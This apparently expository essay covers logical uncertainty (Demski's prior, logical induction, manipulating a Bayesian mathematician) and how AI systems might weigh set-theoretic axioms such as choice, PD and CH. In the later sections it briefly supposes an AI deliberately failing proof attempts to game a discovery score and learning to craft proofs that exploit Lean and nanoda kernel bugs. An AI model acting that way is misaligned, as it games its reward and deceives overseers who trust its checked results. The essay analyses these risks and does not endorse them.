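Coherence does not tie a general claim to its instances very closely. One can coherently give probability 1 to "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1" for every particular number n and still give Con(PA) probability 0. All the completions in the lottery then contain ¬Con(PA), and their models have extra objects beyond the ordinary numbers. Gaifman's condition rules this out:

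P(every number has φ) = the limit, as n grows, of P(0, 1, …, n all have φ).

Mercier and colleagues show that this requirement removes all uncertainty about arithmetic. If a checkable-instance statement is true, PA proves each of its instances, so the right-hand side is 1. If it is false, PA refutes it, so its probability is 0. Repeating the argument for statements with more alternations of "for every" and "there exists" shows that every arithmetical statement gets 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. By Tarski's theorem, no arithmetical formula can define such an assignment, so no computer can produce guesses that converge to it. The requirement would still leave CH open, because forcing can change whether CH holds without changing any arithmetical truth.

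*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), by Marcus Hutter and colleagues, lists desirable properties for probability assignments, such as letting observations confirm general hypotheses, and proves that some assignments have them all. But Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in 2013 that no computable sequence of guesses converges to such an assignment.

A weaker requirement is that the probability of every true checkable-instance statement should approach 1. MIRI's *New report* (2014) presents Sawin and Demski's theorem that if a computer produces guesses that meet this requirement and their limit is coherent, then some short, true statements of the form "for every number there is another such that …" end up with probabilities as close to 0 as one likes.

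The guesses for a true statement can converge to a probability of at most 0.01. Let X be a statement equivalent to "the guesses for X fall below 0.01 infinitely often". Suppose X is false. Then the guesses for X are all at least 0.01 from some step N on. That fact about N is a true checkable-instance statement, so its probability approaches 1. But it implies that X is false, so the guesses for X must approach 0, which contradicts their staying at or above 0.01. X is therefore true, so its guesses keep falling below 0.01 and their limit is at most 0.01.

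### Demski's prior

In 2012 Demski proposed a coherent prior, meaning a set of probabilities to start from, that a computer can approximate in the limit. The method draws statements at random, with shorter ones more likely, and keeps each one that is consistent with the axioms and the statements already kept. Every statement comes up eventually, so the result is a random completion of the axioms. P(A) is the chance that this completion contains A.

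As a toy example, suppose the only statements are CH, its negation, "there is a measurable cardinal" and V = L, and that each draw is equally likely to produce any of them. V = L implies CH and rules out measurable cardinals. Assuming measurable cardinals are consistent, the existence of one is compatible with both CH and its negation.

- If the first draw is CH or V = L, CH ends up true.
- If it is the negation of CH, CH ends up false.
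- If it is the measurable cardinal, V = L is no longer possible, and CH and its negation are equally likely to come up first.

So P(CH) = 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 5/8. The answer changes if we change the list, for example by adding Martin's Maximum, which makes CH false:

| Statements on the list | P(CH) |
|---|---|
| CH, its negation, measurable cardinal | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| The same and V = L | 5/8 ≈ 0.63 |
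| The same, V = L and Martin's Maximum | 7/15 ≈ 0.47 |

These changes do not reflect new evidence, because putting an axiom on the list only gives it a chance to come up before statements that conflict with it. The full version includes every statement, so nobody has to choose a list, but the probabilities still depend on each statement's length in the chosen notation.

Theories like ZFC have infinitely many axioms, and a process that draws single statements may have no chance of keeping them all. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes how Demski, Benja Fallenstein and a co-author therefore modified the prior to draw computer programs that print lists of statements, since a short program can print all the axioms of ZFC. But *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* sketches an argument, with an acknowledged gap, that this version learns poorly from ordinary observations. *Maximize Worst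 Case Bayes Score* proposes a different prior, which gets the best guaranteed accuracy score if an adversary chooses the true completion, though its author thinks Demski's is better. Nobody has shown that one of these priors is the right one.

### How logical induction works

Mercier and colleagues end by looking for a computable function that learns logic as it goes. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, had already found a method that does this by giving up coherence at every finite stage. It treats probabilities as prices in a market:

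1. Each statement φ has a share that is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. On day n the market sets a price P_n(φ) between $0 and $1, at which anyone can buy or sell.
2. A deductive process publishes theorems of T, a finite number each day, until every theorem has appeared or follows by simple logic from those that have.
3. A trader is a program that decides each day what to buy and sell after seeing the prices. Its running time on day n may grow no faster than some fixed power of n, and its orders must change continuously with the prices.
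4. To value a trader's holdings on day n, we consider every way of making statements true or false that agrees with the theorems published so far and with the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not.

A market is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits it.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents. A trader can buy one share every day, and each share is worth $1 once the statement is proved. The trader's gains then grow without limit, so this market is not a logical inductor.

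Traders can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. If CH costs 20 cents and its negation costs 30, ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are worth $10 whether CH is true or false. The trader doesn't need an opinion about CH to know that the two prices should add up to $1.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can run a logical inductor for any theory whose axioms a computer can list. Their algorithm goes through a list of all the permitted traders, limits their losses and combines them into one large trader, giving less weight to those further down the list. Each day it finds prices at which the large trader can gain almost nothing, however the open statements turn out. Such prices exist because the traders' orders change continuously with the prices. Otherwise, a trader could buy a share whenever its price was below 50 cents and sell it whenever the price was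 50 cents or more. It would then gain at any price on a statement that is true exactly if its own price is below 50 cents.

### What it guarantees

The price of each statement converges. If it kept rising above 60 cents and falling below 40 cents forever, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high. The limiting prices are also coherent, since a trader could exploit any lasting violation, as in the example with CH and its negation.

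Many methods, including Demski's prior, are coherent in the limit. The main advantage of logical inductors is that they learn patterns before the deductive process confirms them. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but T can prove this only for one input at a time, by tracing the program's run on that input. Eventually, the inductor assigns each case a probability near 1 before anyone has had time to run the program on that input. If no permitted trader can predict the distant digits of π, the inductor assigns a probability of about 10% to the claim that a given distant digit is 7, until the deductive process determines the digit.

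If T does not refute φ, the final price of φ is above zero. The proof uses a trader that buys one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on. Together the shares cost less than $1. If the price approached zero, the trader would collect an unlimited number of them. Because T never refutes φ, it remains possible that each share is worth $1, so the trader would exploit the market. Similarly, the final price is below 1 if T does not prove φ.

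Garrabrant and colleagues also give a lower bound on the final price of an unrefuted statement,

P(φ) ≥ C × 2^(−k),

where k is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ, and C is a positive constant that depends on the inductor. The bound doesn't favor CH over its negation by much, because a program that prints one needs only a small change to print the other.

Logical inductors also learn that a consistent theory has no proof of a contradiction within any computable length bound, but they don't become certain that the theory is consistent. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the day-n price of "PA has no proof of 0 = 1 with at most f(n) symbols" approaches $1. The same is true of ZFC if it is consistent. But because Con(PA) is undecidable in PA, its price in an inductor for PA converges to a value strictly between $0 and $1. Similarly, for the 215-state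 machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF, the probability that it halts within f(n) steps approaches 0, but the probability that it ever halts does not.

Anyone who thinks that accepting PA commits a person to Con(PA) will find this too cautious. Adding Con(PA) to the axioms gives an inductor for the stronger theory, but that inductor assigns an intermediate probability to the stronger theory's own consistency statement.

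We also can't, in general, calculate when these guarantees take effect. Suppose we could calculate, for every statement, a deadline by which its price would be above 90 cents for good if it were a theorem, and likewise for every other level below $1. We could then test whether φ is a theorem by searching for a proof while watching its price. If φ is not a theorem, its final price is below $1, so the price would eventually miss one of these deadlines. A computer could therefore decide what T proves, which is impossible.

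### The final price of an undecidable statement

All logical inductors assign a theorem probability 1 in the limit, but their limiting probabilities for an undecidable statement can differ greatly. The results in *Logical Induction* imply that for every such statement, there are inductors whose limiting probabilities are as close to 0 or 1 as one likes.

To show this for CH, start with an inductor for ZFC in which the final price of CH is 0.5. Add ten new symbols to the language, each standing for a statement about which the axioms say nothing, like the result of a coin toss. There are 1,024 ways for these statements to be true or false, and their final prices add up to 1, so at least one pattern B has a final price of 1/1,024 or less. Now condition all the prices on "CH or B". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning an inductor on a statement gives an inductor for the theory with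 that statement added. Here, the added statement has no consequences for ordinary set theory, because one can always make it true by letting the new symbols follow pattern B. So if we ignore the new symbols, we still have a logical inductor for ZFC. Its final price for CH is

P(CH) / P(CH or B) ≥ 0.5 / (0.5 + 1/1,024) ≈ 0.998.

Conditioning on "not CH, or B" instead gives an inductor whose final price for CH is about 0.002 or less. Both inductors satisfy the criterion and learn every theorem of ZFC. The same construction works for questions where there is clearly a fact of the matter, such as whether the 215-state machine halts.

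Proofs can still change the probability of an undecidable statement by connecting it to others, as Steel did with the proper forcing axiom and projective determinacy. But such theorems only restrict which combinations of credences are coherent. Even when the reasoner knows them all, its credences within those limits depend on its prior. The prior consists of the weights on statements in Demski's method, and of the traders and their budgets in the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues.

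Any other reasons for believing an axiom, such as its fit with the concept of set, must therefore affect the prior. A prior that favors simple theories does not avoid the issue, since it would raise the probability of V = L, which most set theorists reject.

### Steering credence with true theorems

A Bayesian mathematician might start with a computable prior and update it on each new theorem. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that someone who chooses which theorems to present can manipulate the mathematician's beliefs without saying anything false.

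Suppose the mathematician has credence 1/2 in an undecidable statement A and thinks that, if A is true, B has a 50% chance of being true. The manipulator proves that A implies B. This rules out "A and not B", which had probability 1/4, so the credence in A falls to (1/4) / (3/4) = 1/3. A second theorem of this kind lowers it to 1/5, a third to 1/9, and a tenth to 1/1,025. The manipulator can then raise it again by proving surprising consequences of "not A", and can repeat the cycle as often as they like.

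The manipulator never runs out of suitable theorems. Suppose that, assuming A is true, the mathematician gave a credence of at least 2/3 to every statement that follows from A and the axioms. Every statement that A and the axioms refute would then have a credence of at most 1/3. A computer could use these credences to separate the provable statements from the refutable ones, but logicians have proved that no algorithm can do this. So A always has some consequence that the mathematician would find fairly surprising.

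The Banach–Tarski theorem, for example, is a surprising consequence of the axiom of choice, so learning it can lower someone's credence in the axiom. Someone who heard about such consequences but not about the odd consequences of rejecting choice would have a distorted view.

Updating on the fact that a statement is provable, instead of on the statement itself, does not help. *An Untrollable Mathematician* presents a prior, found by Sam Eisenstat, that solves the problem. Like Demski's prior, it draws statements at random, but it rejects only those that contradict earlier ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not", so its probabilities can be computed to any accuracy. Eisenstat also treats the random sequence as a prediction of the order in which the mathematician will learn things. When the mathematician hears a theorem, they update on the fact that this statement came next in the sequence.

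The credence in A is then always the chance that the random process adds A when it continues from the theorems announced so far. If each draw produces A with probability 0.05 and its negation with probability 0.04, the credence in A stays between 0.05 and 0.96 until the announced theorems settle A, because either statement could be drawn next. The credences also converge, and their limits depend only on which statements the mathematician eventually hears, not on their order. If those statements include all the theorems of T, the limiting credences are coherent. A manipulator could still influence the limits by withholding some theorems forever.

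A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* objects that the protection is weak for most statements. The probabilities of drawing each statement add up to 1, so at most 100 statements can have a probability of 0.01 or more. For nearly all others, a manipulator may still be able to cause large swings in the credence before it settles. Giving a statement and its negation more weight in the draw protects it better, but the weights also affect the mathematician's final credence.

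## Could an AI system use any of these criteria?

Set theorists defend a new axiom by appealing to the concept of set, to the axiom's consequences, or to what it lets them do. AI systems now prove research-level theorems, and their proofs also need axioms. So far, people have mostly chosen those axioms, often without noticing, by choosing the software that checks the proofs.

### The axioms that come with Lean

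Many AI provers write their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Lean is based on types instead of sets. A type is a kind of object, such as "whole number". A statement is also a type, and its members are its proofs. The reference manual for Lean lists seven standard axioms, of which three are important in ordinary mathematics:

- Propositional extensionality: two statements that imply each other are equal.
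- Quotients: if we decide to treat certain objects as the same, such as the fractions 1/2 and 2/4, there is a type in which they are equal.
- Choice: given a proof that a type has a member, we can obtain a member.

Lean's textbook says that the axiom of choice "magically produces 'data' from a proposition". Given a proof that something exists, the axiom supplies such an object, even if the proof doesn't describe one.

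Lean's users rarely make a conscious decision to use the axiom of choice. In *Any collection of Equivalent formulations of the AOC?*, Van Vels (2026) asked other users for Lean proofs that various statements are equivalent to the axiom. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that such a proof would probably use choice by accident, which would make it worthless. He said that Lean and its main library, Mathlib, treat choice and "universes" as true by an implicit design decision. His example was a one-word automated proof of "P or not P", which uses all three of Lean's standard axioms, including choice. Damiano Testa added that another automated method uses all three to prove "True".

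Anyone who wants to study choice in Lean can instead define ZF as an object inside Lean and prove theorems about what follows from it. The Flypitch project did this to verify that ZFC does not decide the continuum hypothesis (CH). Lean is then only the background theory, so using choice in Lean does not add it to ZF.

Lean's strength depends more on its universes than on its axioms. A universe is a type whose members are themselves types, and each universe belongs to a larger one. Universes play the same role as inaccessible cardinals in set theory. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026) shows that if Lean proves an arithmetical statement, then so does ZFC with some finite number of inaccessible cardinals. Conversely, for each n, Lean proves that ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals is consistent. So Lean proves Con(ZFC), and therefore that the 215-state machine searching for a contradiction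 in ZF never halts.

Dropping the three axioms would not make Lean's assumptions much weaker. In *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)*, Carneiro (2026) replaced all three with only the law of excluded middle, kept two universes, and showed that the resulting theory still proves ZF consistent. Logicians had expected it to be much weaker than ZF. Universes are part of the type theory itself, so the command that lists the axioms a Lean proof uses does not include them, and someone who reads the list could easily miss the strongest assumption.

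Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes Anthropic's 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. By the result in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, ZFC with some finite number of inaccessible cardinals also proves the theorem. Because the theorem is a checkable-instance statement, it is true if those axioms are consistent, whether or not inaccessible cardinals exist.

Lean does not settle CH or projective determinacy (PD), provided that the relevant large cardinals are consistent. One can interpret Lean's types as sets in any universe with enough inaccessible cardinals, and forcing can make CH true or false in such a universe while preserving those cardinals. PD is far stronger than anything Lean can prove. To use either statement in Lean, an AI system has to add it as an assumption.

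### The Partition Principle

In October 2026 an AI system answered one of the oldest questions in set theory about which statements imply which others. The Partition Principle, the first theorem on Zermelo's list, states that a set divided into non-empty, non-overlapping parts has no more parts than members. The axiom of choice immediately implies this, because it lets us choose one member from each part, and different parts give different members.

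Russell conjectured in 1906 that the Partition Principle is equivalent to the axiom of choice, according to Gilson's *Iterating PP-packages without Choice* (2026). The set theorist Asaf Karagila, in *On the Partition Principle*, calls this the oldest open problem in set theory. Gilson announced in January 2026 that the Partition Principle does not imply choice, but later withdrew the main theorem.

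On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model. One, which *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists under logic, proves that the Partition Principle does not imply the axiom of choice. It came with Lean code. So there can be a universe of sets in which ZF and the Partition Principle hold but choice fails. Solovay's model is not such a universe, because the Partition Principle fails there too.

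The theorem removes one possible argument for choice. If the Partition Principle had been equivalent to choice, as the statement that every vector space has a basis is, anyone who found the principle obvious would have had to accept choice too. For example, someone with credence 0.95 in the Partition Principle and 0.8 in choice can now keep both numbers, whereas equivalence would have forced them to change at least one.

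But the theorem does not show whether either statement is true. ZFC is as consistent as before, and so is the weaker theory in which choice fails. Someone who rejected choice because of the Banach–Tarski theorem can now add the Partition Principle to ZF without bringing choice back, but there is no new reason to doubt choice for those who accepted it because of Hadamard's idea of an arbitrary set.

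Two days after the release, Karagila (2026), in *OpenAI, the Partition Principle, and mathematics*, explained why he would not send OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the bottle of whisky he had promised for a solution. After more than 15 years of work on the axiom of choice, he can usually skim a paper in his field and see the strategy, but he could not do so here. He called the paper "unclear, muddled", criticized its choice of references and lemmas, and said a journal should reject it without review. He was objecting to the writing, not the correctness of the proof, and had not looked at the Lean code, which was enormous. He also compared the release to a denial-of-service attack, since experts would have to stop their own work to make sense of hundreds of such papers.

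On the day of the release, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised better exposition in future. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and said the company had asked outside experts to organize groups to understand a new set of results.

A proof's readability matters more for choosing axioms than for settling what they imply. A checked proof would be enough to establish that the Partition Principle does not imply choice. But someone deciding whether to accept choice would want to know what a universe looks like where the principle holds but choice fails. That universe might seem an attractive alternative to ZFC if sets of real numbers behaved well in it, but not if the construction relied on some artificial pathology. Set theorists weigh PD by this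 sort of detail, which they can't get from a proof that nobody can follow.

### Plausibility learned from people

The people who proposed criteria for accepting axioms had human mathematicians in mind, so applying the criteria to machines takes some extrapolation. The appeal to the concept of set is the hardest to transfer. A language model learns what sounds plausible from human writing, including set theorists' arguments. If its output favors PD, that may only be because most specialists who wrote about PD find it convincing.

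Bayes' theorem shows how little this agreement is worth. Suppose a person already knows what the specialists think and has credence 0.6 in PD. A model trained on the specialists' papers then endorses PD. If it had a 95% chance of doing so whether or not PD is true, the credence should stay at 0.6. If the model adds a little judgment of its own, so that the chance would fall to 90% if PD were false, the new credence is

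(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.90) ≈ 0.61.

Asking a thousand copies of the model would add almost nothing, because they all learned from the same texts.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) discuss the related question of which theorems are interesting. They think human judgments of interest may have an objective part, which a computer could calculate, but that our biology, social lives and experience of the physical world also shape them. If judgments about axioms are similar, a model trained on human texts absorbs both parts together, and we can't tell from its verdict which part produced it.

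Training a system without human mathematics could reduce the dependence on human opinion. *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (Ota, Osa and Harada, 2026) describes an agent that starts with three axioms of propositional logic (the logic of "not" and "if … then") and one rule of inference. Without seeing human proofs or texts during training, it discovered tens of thousands of theorems and found proofs for problems that people had written. If a similar agent for set theory came to favor PD, its agreement would be better evidence than a language model's. But an agent can't practice choosing axioms in propositional logic, because adding any general law that the axioms don't already prove would produce a contradiction.

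One can test a language model's answers about independent statements without knowing which statements are true, because its credences should at least be coherent. If asked about V = L in one conversation and CH in another, the model should give CH at least as high a credence as V = L, since V = L implies CH. Its credence in the proper forcing axiom should not exceed its credence in PD or in the negation of CH, because the axiom implies both. Its credence should also stay the same when a statement is reworded, for example from "no set of real numbers has an intermediate size" to "there are exactly ℵ₁ real numbers".

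Another test is to tell the model that a statement is independent of PA and see what it infers. If each instance of the statement can be checked by computation, as with Goldbach's conjecture, the model should conclude that the statement is true. It should not conclude this about independent statements in general. A model that fails these tests has no stable opinion worth consulting. Passing them is much weaker evidence that its opinions are reliable, since a model can have coherent credences and still be confidently wrong about every independent statement.

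Machines can contribute more when someone writes the concept down. For example, a prover could start from Boolos's axioms about stages, work out which axioms of set theory follow, and look for contradictions. The contradiction in Frege's Basic Law V takes only a few lines to derive, and a modern prover would find it quickly. This makes one part of the intrinsic argument checkable, but people still have to agree that the written axioms capture what they mean by "set", which is largely what Gödel and Feferman disagreed about.

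### Predictions in bulk

Gödel's idea of testing an axiom by its verifiable consequences suits machines better. An agent could derive hundreds of consequences of a proposed axiom and try to prove each one without the axiom. Martin took five years to find a proof of Borel determinacy without large cardinals. OpenAI reports that its average result in October 2026 used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

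The number of successes would be a poor measure of the evidence. Suppose an agent derives 1,000 consequences of an axiom A, and ZFC proves 50 of them and leaves the rest open. One would expect this record of 50 successes and no failures even if A were merely consistent with ZFC. And if the agent only tried to prove the consequences and never to refute them, it could not have found a failure anyway.

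A better question is how likely the agent was to find a contradiction if there was one. Call this probability q, and let r be the credence that A is inconsistent with ZFC before the search. If the search finds no contradiction, the new credence in inconsistency is

r(1 − q) / (1 − rq).

If r = 0.3, a weak search (q = 0.1) lowers it only to about 0.28, while a thorough search (q = 0.9) lowers it to about 0.04. The agent should therefore try as hard to refute the consequences as to prove them, and concentrate on those that seem most likely to be false.

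An AI system that can derive consequences easily will also produce many that are not really new. If it has 20 confirmed consequences, it can join them in pairs with "and" to get 190 more, but these add no evidence. Barkeshli and colleagues use this kind of padding to show how fast the set of provable statements grows. If each step joins all the statements from the previous step in pairs, k statements become roughly k², then k⁴, then k⁸.

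To guard against selective reporting, researchers could fix the list of consequences before the search begins and publish the unsettled cases along with the successes. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems and produced results on 372, which lets readers judge the success rate. It also reports that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts. In a test of an axiom, the prompts would matter because they would show whether anyone had asked the model to look for refutations.

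An agent that chooses which consequences to look for can steer its own credence up or down with true theorems, just as the manipulator can mislead a Bayesian mathematician by presenting a biased selection. Even an unbiased search would not help the agent choose between CH and its negation.

### Scores for fruitfulness

A machine can only judge whether an axiom is useful if it has a goal, and different goals favor different axioms. If designers reward an agent for settling as many set-theoretic questions as possible, it will rate V = L highly, but it will probably reject V = L if they reward it for allowing as many kinds of structure as possible, as Maddy's rule "maximize" recommends. Since the agent's judgment depends mostly on the reward its designers chose, it is not independent support for their choice.

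Barkeshli and colleagues propose several measures of a theorem's importance that a computer could use. One is efficiency,

E(P) = m(P) / l(P),

where l(P) is the length of the statement P, and m(P) is the total length of all the statements in its least complex proof. A theorem with a short statement and an unavoidably long proof is efficient, because quoting it saves a lot of work. If the statement has 20 symbols and the proof has 2,000, then E = 100. They also consider how many other important results depend on a theorem, and whether it connects otherwise separate fields. Over all of mathematics m(P) is not computable, so in practice one has to calculate it within some finite body of mathematics, and the score depends on which one.

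This measure does not work directly for axioms. If we adopt P as an axiom, its proof is just the statement itself, so E falls to 1. The natural replacement is to add up how much an axiom shortens the proofs of other theorems. But that score has serious flaws:

- It rewards contradictions. Suppose a library has 1,000 theorems whose proofs average 10,000 lines, and a proposed axiom contradicts the others by a proof of 50,000 lines. Once the contradiction is available as a lemma, every theorem takes a few lines, and the library shrinks from 10 million lines to fewer than 60,000.
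- An agent that helps choose the library can fill it with theorems that suit its axiom. Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's result guarantees that suitable ones exist for any independent statement, including CH and its negation.
- A long proof may only mean that nobody has looked hard for a short one.

Ota and colleagues use a score that shows how the last problem could arise. Their agent keeps theorems that are general and hard to prove again. If it has tried n times to prove a theorem and succeeded m times, it estimates its chance of success as (m + 1) / (n + 2), and it gives priority to theorems with low estimates. A theorem proved once in 18 attempts gets 0.1, and one proved 17 times in 18 gets 0.9, so the agent would add the first to its library sooner. This works well in their experiments, where the agent learns by imitating its own successful proofs and the theorems it keeps also help language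 models with proofs. But if a system were rewarded for discovering "useful" theorems under this score, it could increase its reward by deliberately failing some proof attempts.

Barkeshli and colleagues want independent checks, including evaluation by people, on what an agent selects as a discovery. These checks would catch the cruder ways of gaming the score, but would also bring back the human judgments that the score was meant to replace. Their ten criteria for a discovery agent cover new theorems, definitions and research programs, but not new axioms. They do mention Gödel's and Woodin's search for "fruitful" axioms, and suggest that the ease of proving the same fact in different systems is useful data for comparing the systems. They leave open whether mathematicians will eventually agree on one foundation.

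That comparison could still be informative if people fixed the goal and the library in advance. For example, analysts could choose 500 open problems about projective sets and let an agent work on them under V = L and under PD. The results would show which axiom is more convenient for those analysts. A Thin Realist could count this as evidence that the axiom is true, but anyone who thinks sets exist independently of mathematicians would need a further argument.

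### Labeling each result with its axioms

A more cautious policy is for a machine to use any axiom but list the assumptions behind every result. Lean already records which of its axioms each proof uses. In *Geometric Measurements of the Axiom of Choice in Neural Proof Embeddings*, Mendoza Smith used these records to sort 471,260 entries in Mathlib by whether they depend on the axiom of choice, directly or through earlier results. Mendoza Smith then represented 42,355 theorems by their sequences of proof steps and found that dependence on choice leaves a measurable pattern in these sequences, with consequences for neural provers.

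The labels describe a particular proof, which may use axioms the theorem does not need. Lean's automated proof of "True" carries the label "choice", and so do many proofs of arithmetical theorems that ZF can prove without it. A label also does not guarantee that the formal statement is the intended one. One example from Xena looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but allows the numbers to be 0, which makes it false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that come with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem.

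Realists, pluralists and formalists could all use the same library if each result were accurately labeled with the axioms it assumes. But the labels don't help anyone decide which axioms to use next or how much to rely on a result. For example, the result that a certain program never halts might be labeled "assumes a huge cardinal". Someone deciding whether to run that program still needs a credence that the result is true.

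### An example with three statements

Suppose an agent looks after a power station's software. The operators ask how confident it is in Con(ZFC), PD and CH, and whether it will approve controllers whose safety proofs use ZFC, ZFC + PD or ZFC + CH. Each proof guarantees that the controller never shuts down by mistake, which is a checkable-instance statement, and that it eventually responds to every request.

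The second guarantee requires 1-consistency, because a theory that is merely consistent can prove that a program will finish when it never does. The table lists what must be true for each guarantee to be reliable.

| The proof uses | "It never shuts down by mistake" | "It responds to every request" |
|---|---|---|
| ZFC | ZFC is consistent | ZFC is 1-consistent |
| ZFC + PD | ZFC + PD is consistent | ZFC + PD is 1-consistent |
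| ZFC + CH | ZFC is consistent | ZFC is 1-consistent |

The last row is the same as the first because CH adds no arithmetical theorems to ZFC.

As evidence for Con(ZFC), the agent can cite a century of mathematics without a known contradiction, and it can search for one itself. It can also produce a Lean proof of Con(ZFC), but this should not raise its confidence much. Lean assumes more than ZFC, so the agent should be no more confident that Lean's axioms are consistent than that ZFC's are.

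A proof of 0 = 1 from ZFC would refute the belief, but the agent would first have to check that the proof was real. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers. As skybrian recounts in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the disproof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the part of the program that checks proofs, rather than a fault in the axioms. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False" three days later, and the developers posted a fix within an hour of the report.

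Suppose, for illustration, that in a given year the chance that a bug produces a false contradiction is 0.02, and the chance that someone finds a real one is 0.0001. If exactly one of these has happened, the agent should assign a probability of 0.0001/0.0201, or about 0.5%, to the contradiction being real. If a second checker that would accept a false proof only one time in 100 also accepts this one, the probability rises to 0.0001/(0.0001 + 0.0002), or about 33%.

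The second checker is less reassuring if someone designed the proof to deceive. The release notes for Lean (2026) report that a separate checker, nanoda, did not have the July bug, but that Kumar could write a single proof that exploited both that bug in Lean and an unrelated one in nanoda. An AI system that earns rewards for accepted proofs might learn to do this. The agent should therefore ask for a short derivation that people can read. It should also check whether the contradiction needs Lean's universes, since one that does would not refute ZFC.

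The decision about the first controller does depend on Con(ZFC). If the agent has credence 0.99 in it and a mistaken shutdown would cost $1 million, the expected loss from relying on ZFC's consistency is at most 0.01 × $1 million = $10,000. But a controller's safety proof probably needs only a small part of ZFC. If the agent could rewrite the proof in PA for $500 of computing time, that would be worth doing, because PA is more likely to be consistent. An agent that has to approve its own successors has another reason to care about consistency, because of the obstacle Löb's theorem creates.

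**PD.** The agent needs to separate its belief that PD is true from its belief that ZFC + PD is consistent. Suppose its credences are 0.6 and 0.95, respectively. Only the second is relevant to whether the controller will shut down by mistake, and it limits the expected loss to $50,000. The agent could believe that PD is false, or that there is no fact about it, and still approve the controller. Someone who believes V = L but accepts that Woodin cardinals are consistent would make the same decision.

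A contradiction in ZFC with some finite number of Woodin cardinals would refute PD, because PD implies that there are models with any finite number of them. Without such a contradiction, the agent could still test the convergence that impresses Steel and Koellner. It would ask set theorists to list strong theories they consider natural, and only then try to derive PD or its negation from each. A natural theory at least as strong as PD that refuted it would be significant evidence against PD. A long list of new theories that all imply PD would be weaker evidence for it, since the derivations might all work for the same reason.

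No guarantee about a controller depends on CH, so the agent should approve or reject the third controller on the same grounds as the first.

If the operators still want a credence, the agent should report two probabilities, one that CH has a truth value and one that CH is true if it has a truth value. A refutation of the HOD Conjecture would lower the second probability, but no result of this kind would refute CH, and there would be no agreed way to settle a bet on it.

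Some decisions do relate closely to CH. A research institute might ask the agent whether to fund work on Ultimate L or on forcing axioms. The agent would need to estimate how likely each program is to produce good theorems. For some of the questions involved, such as whether the HOD Conjecture is true, a proof could eventually show that the agent's estimate was too low. The agent could give the institute useful advice without deciding whether CH is true.
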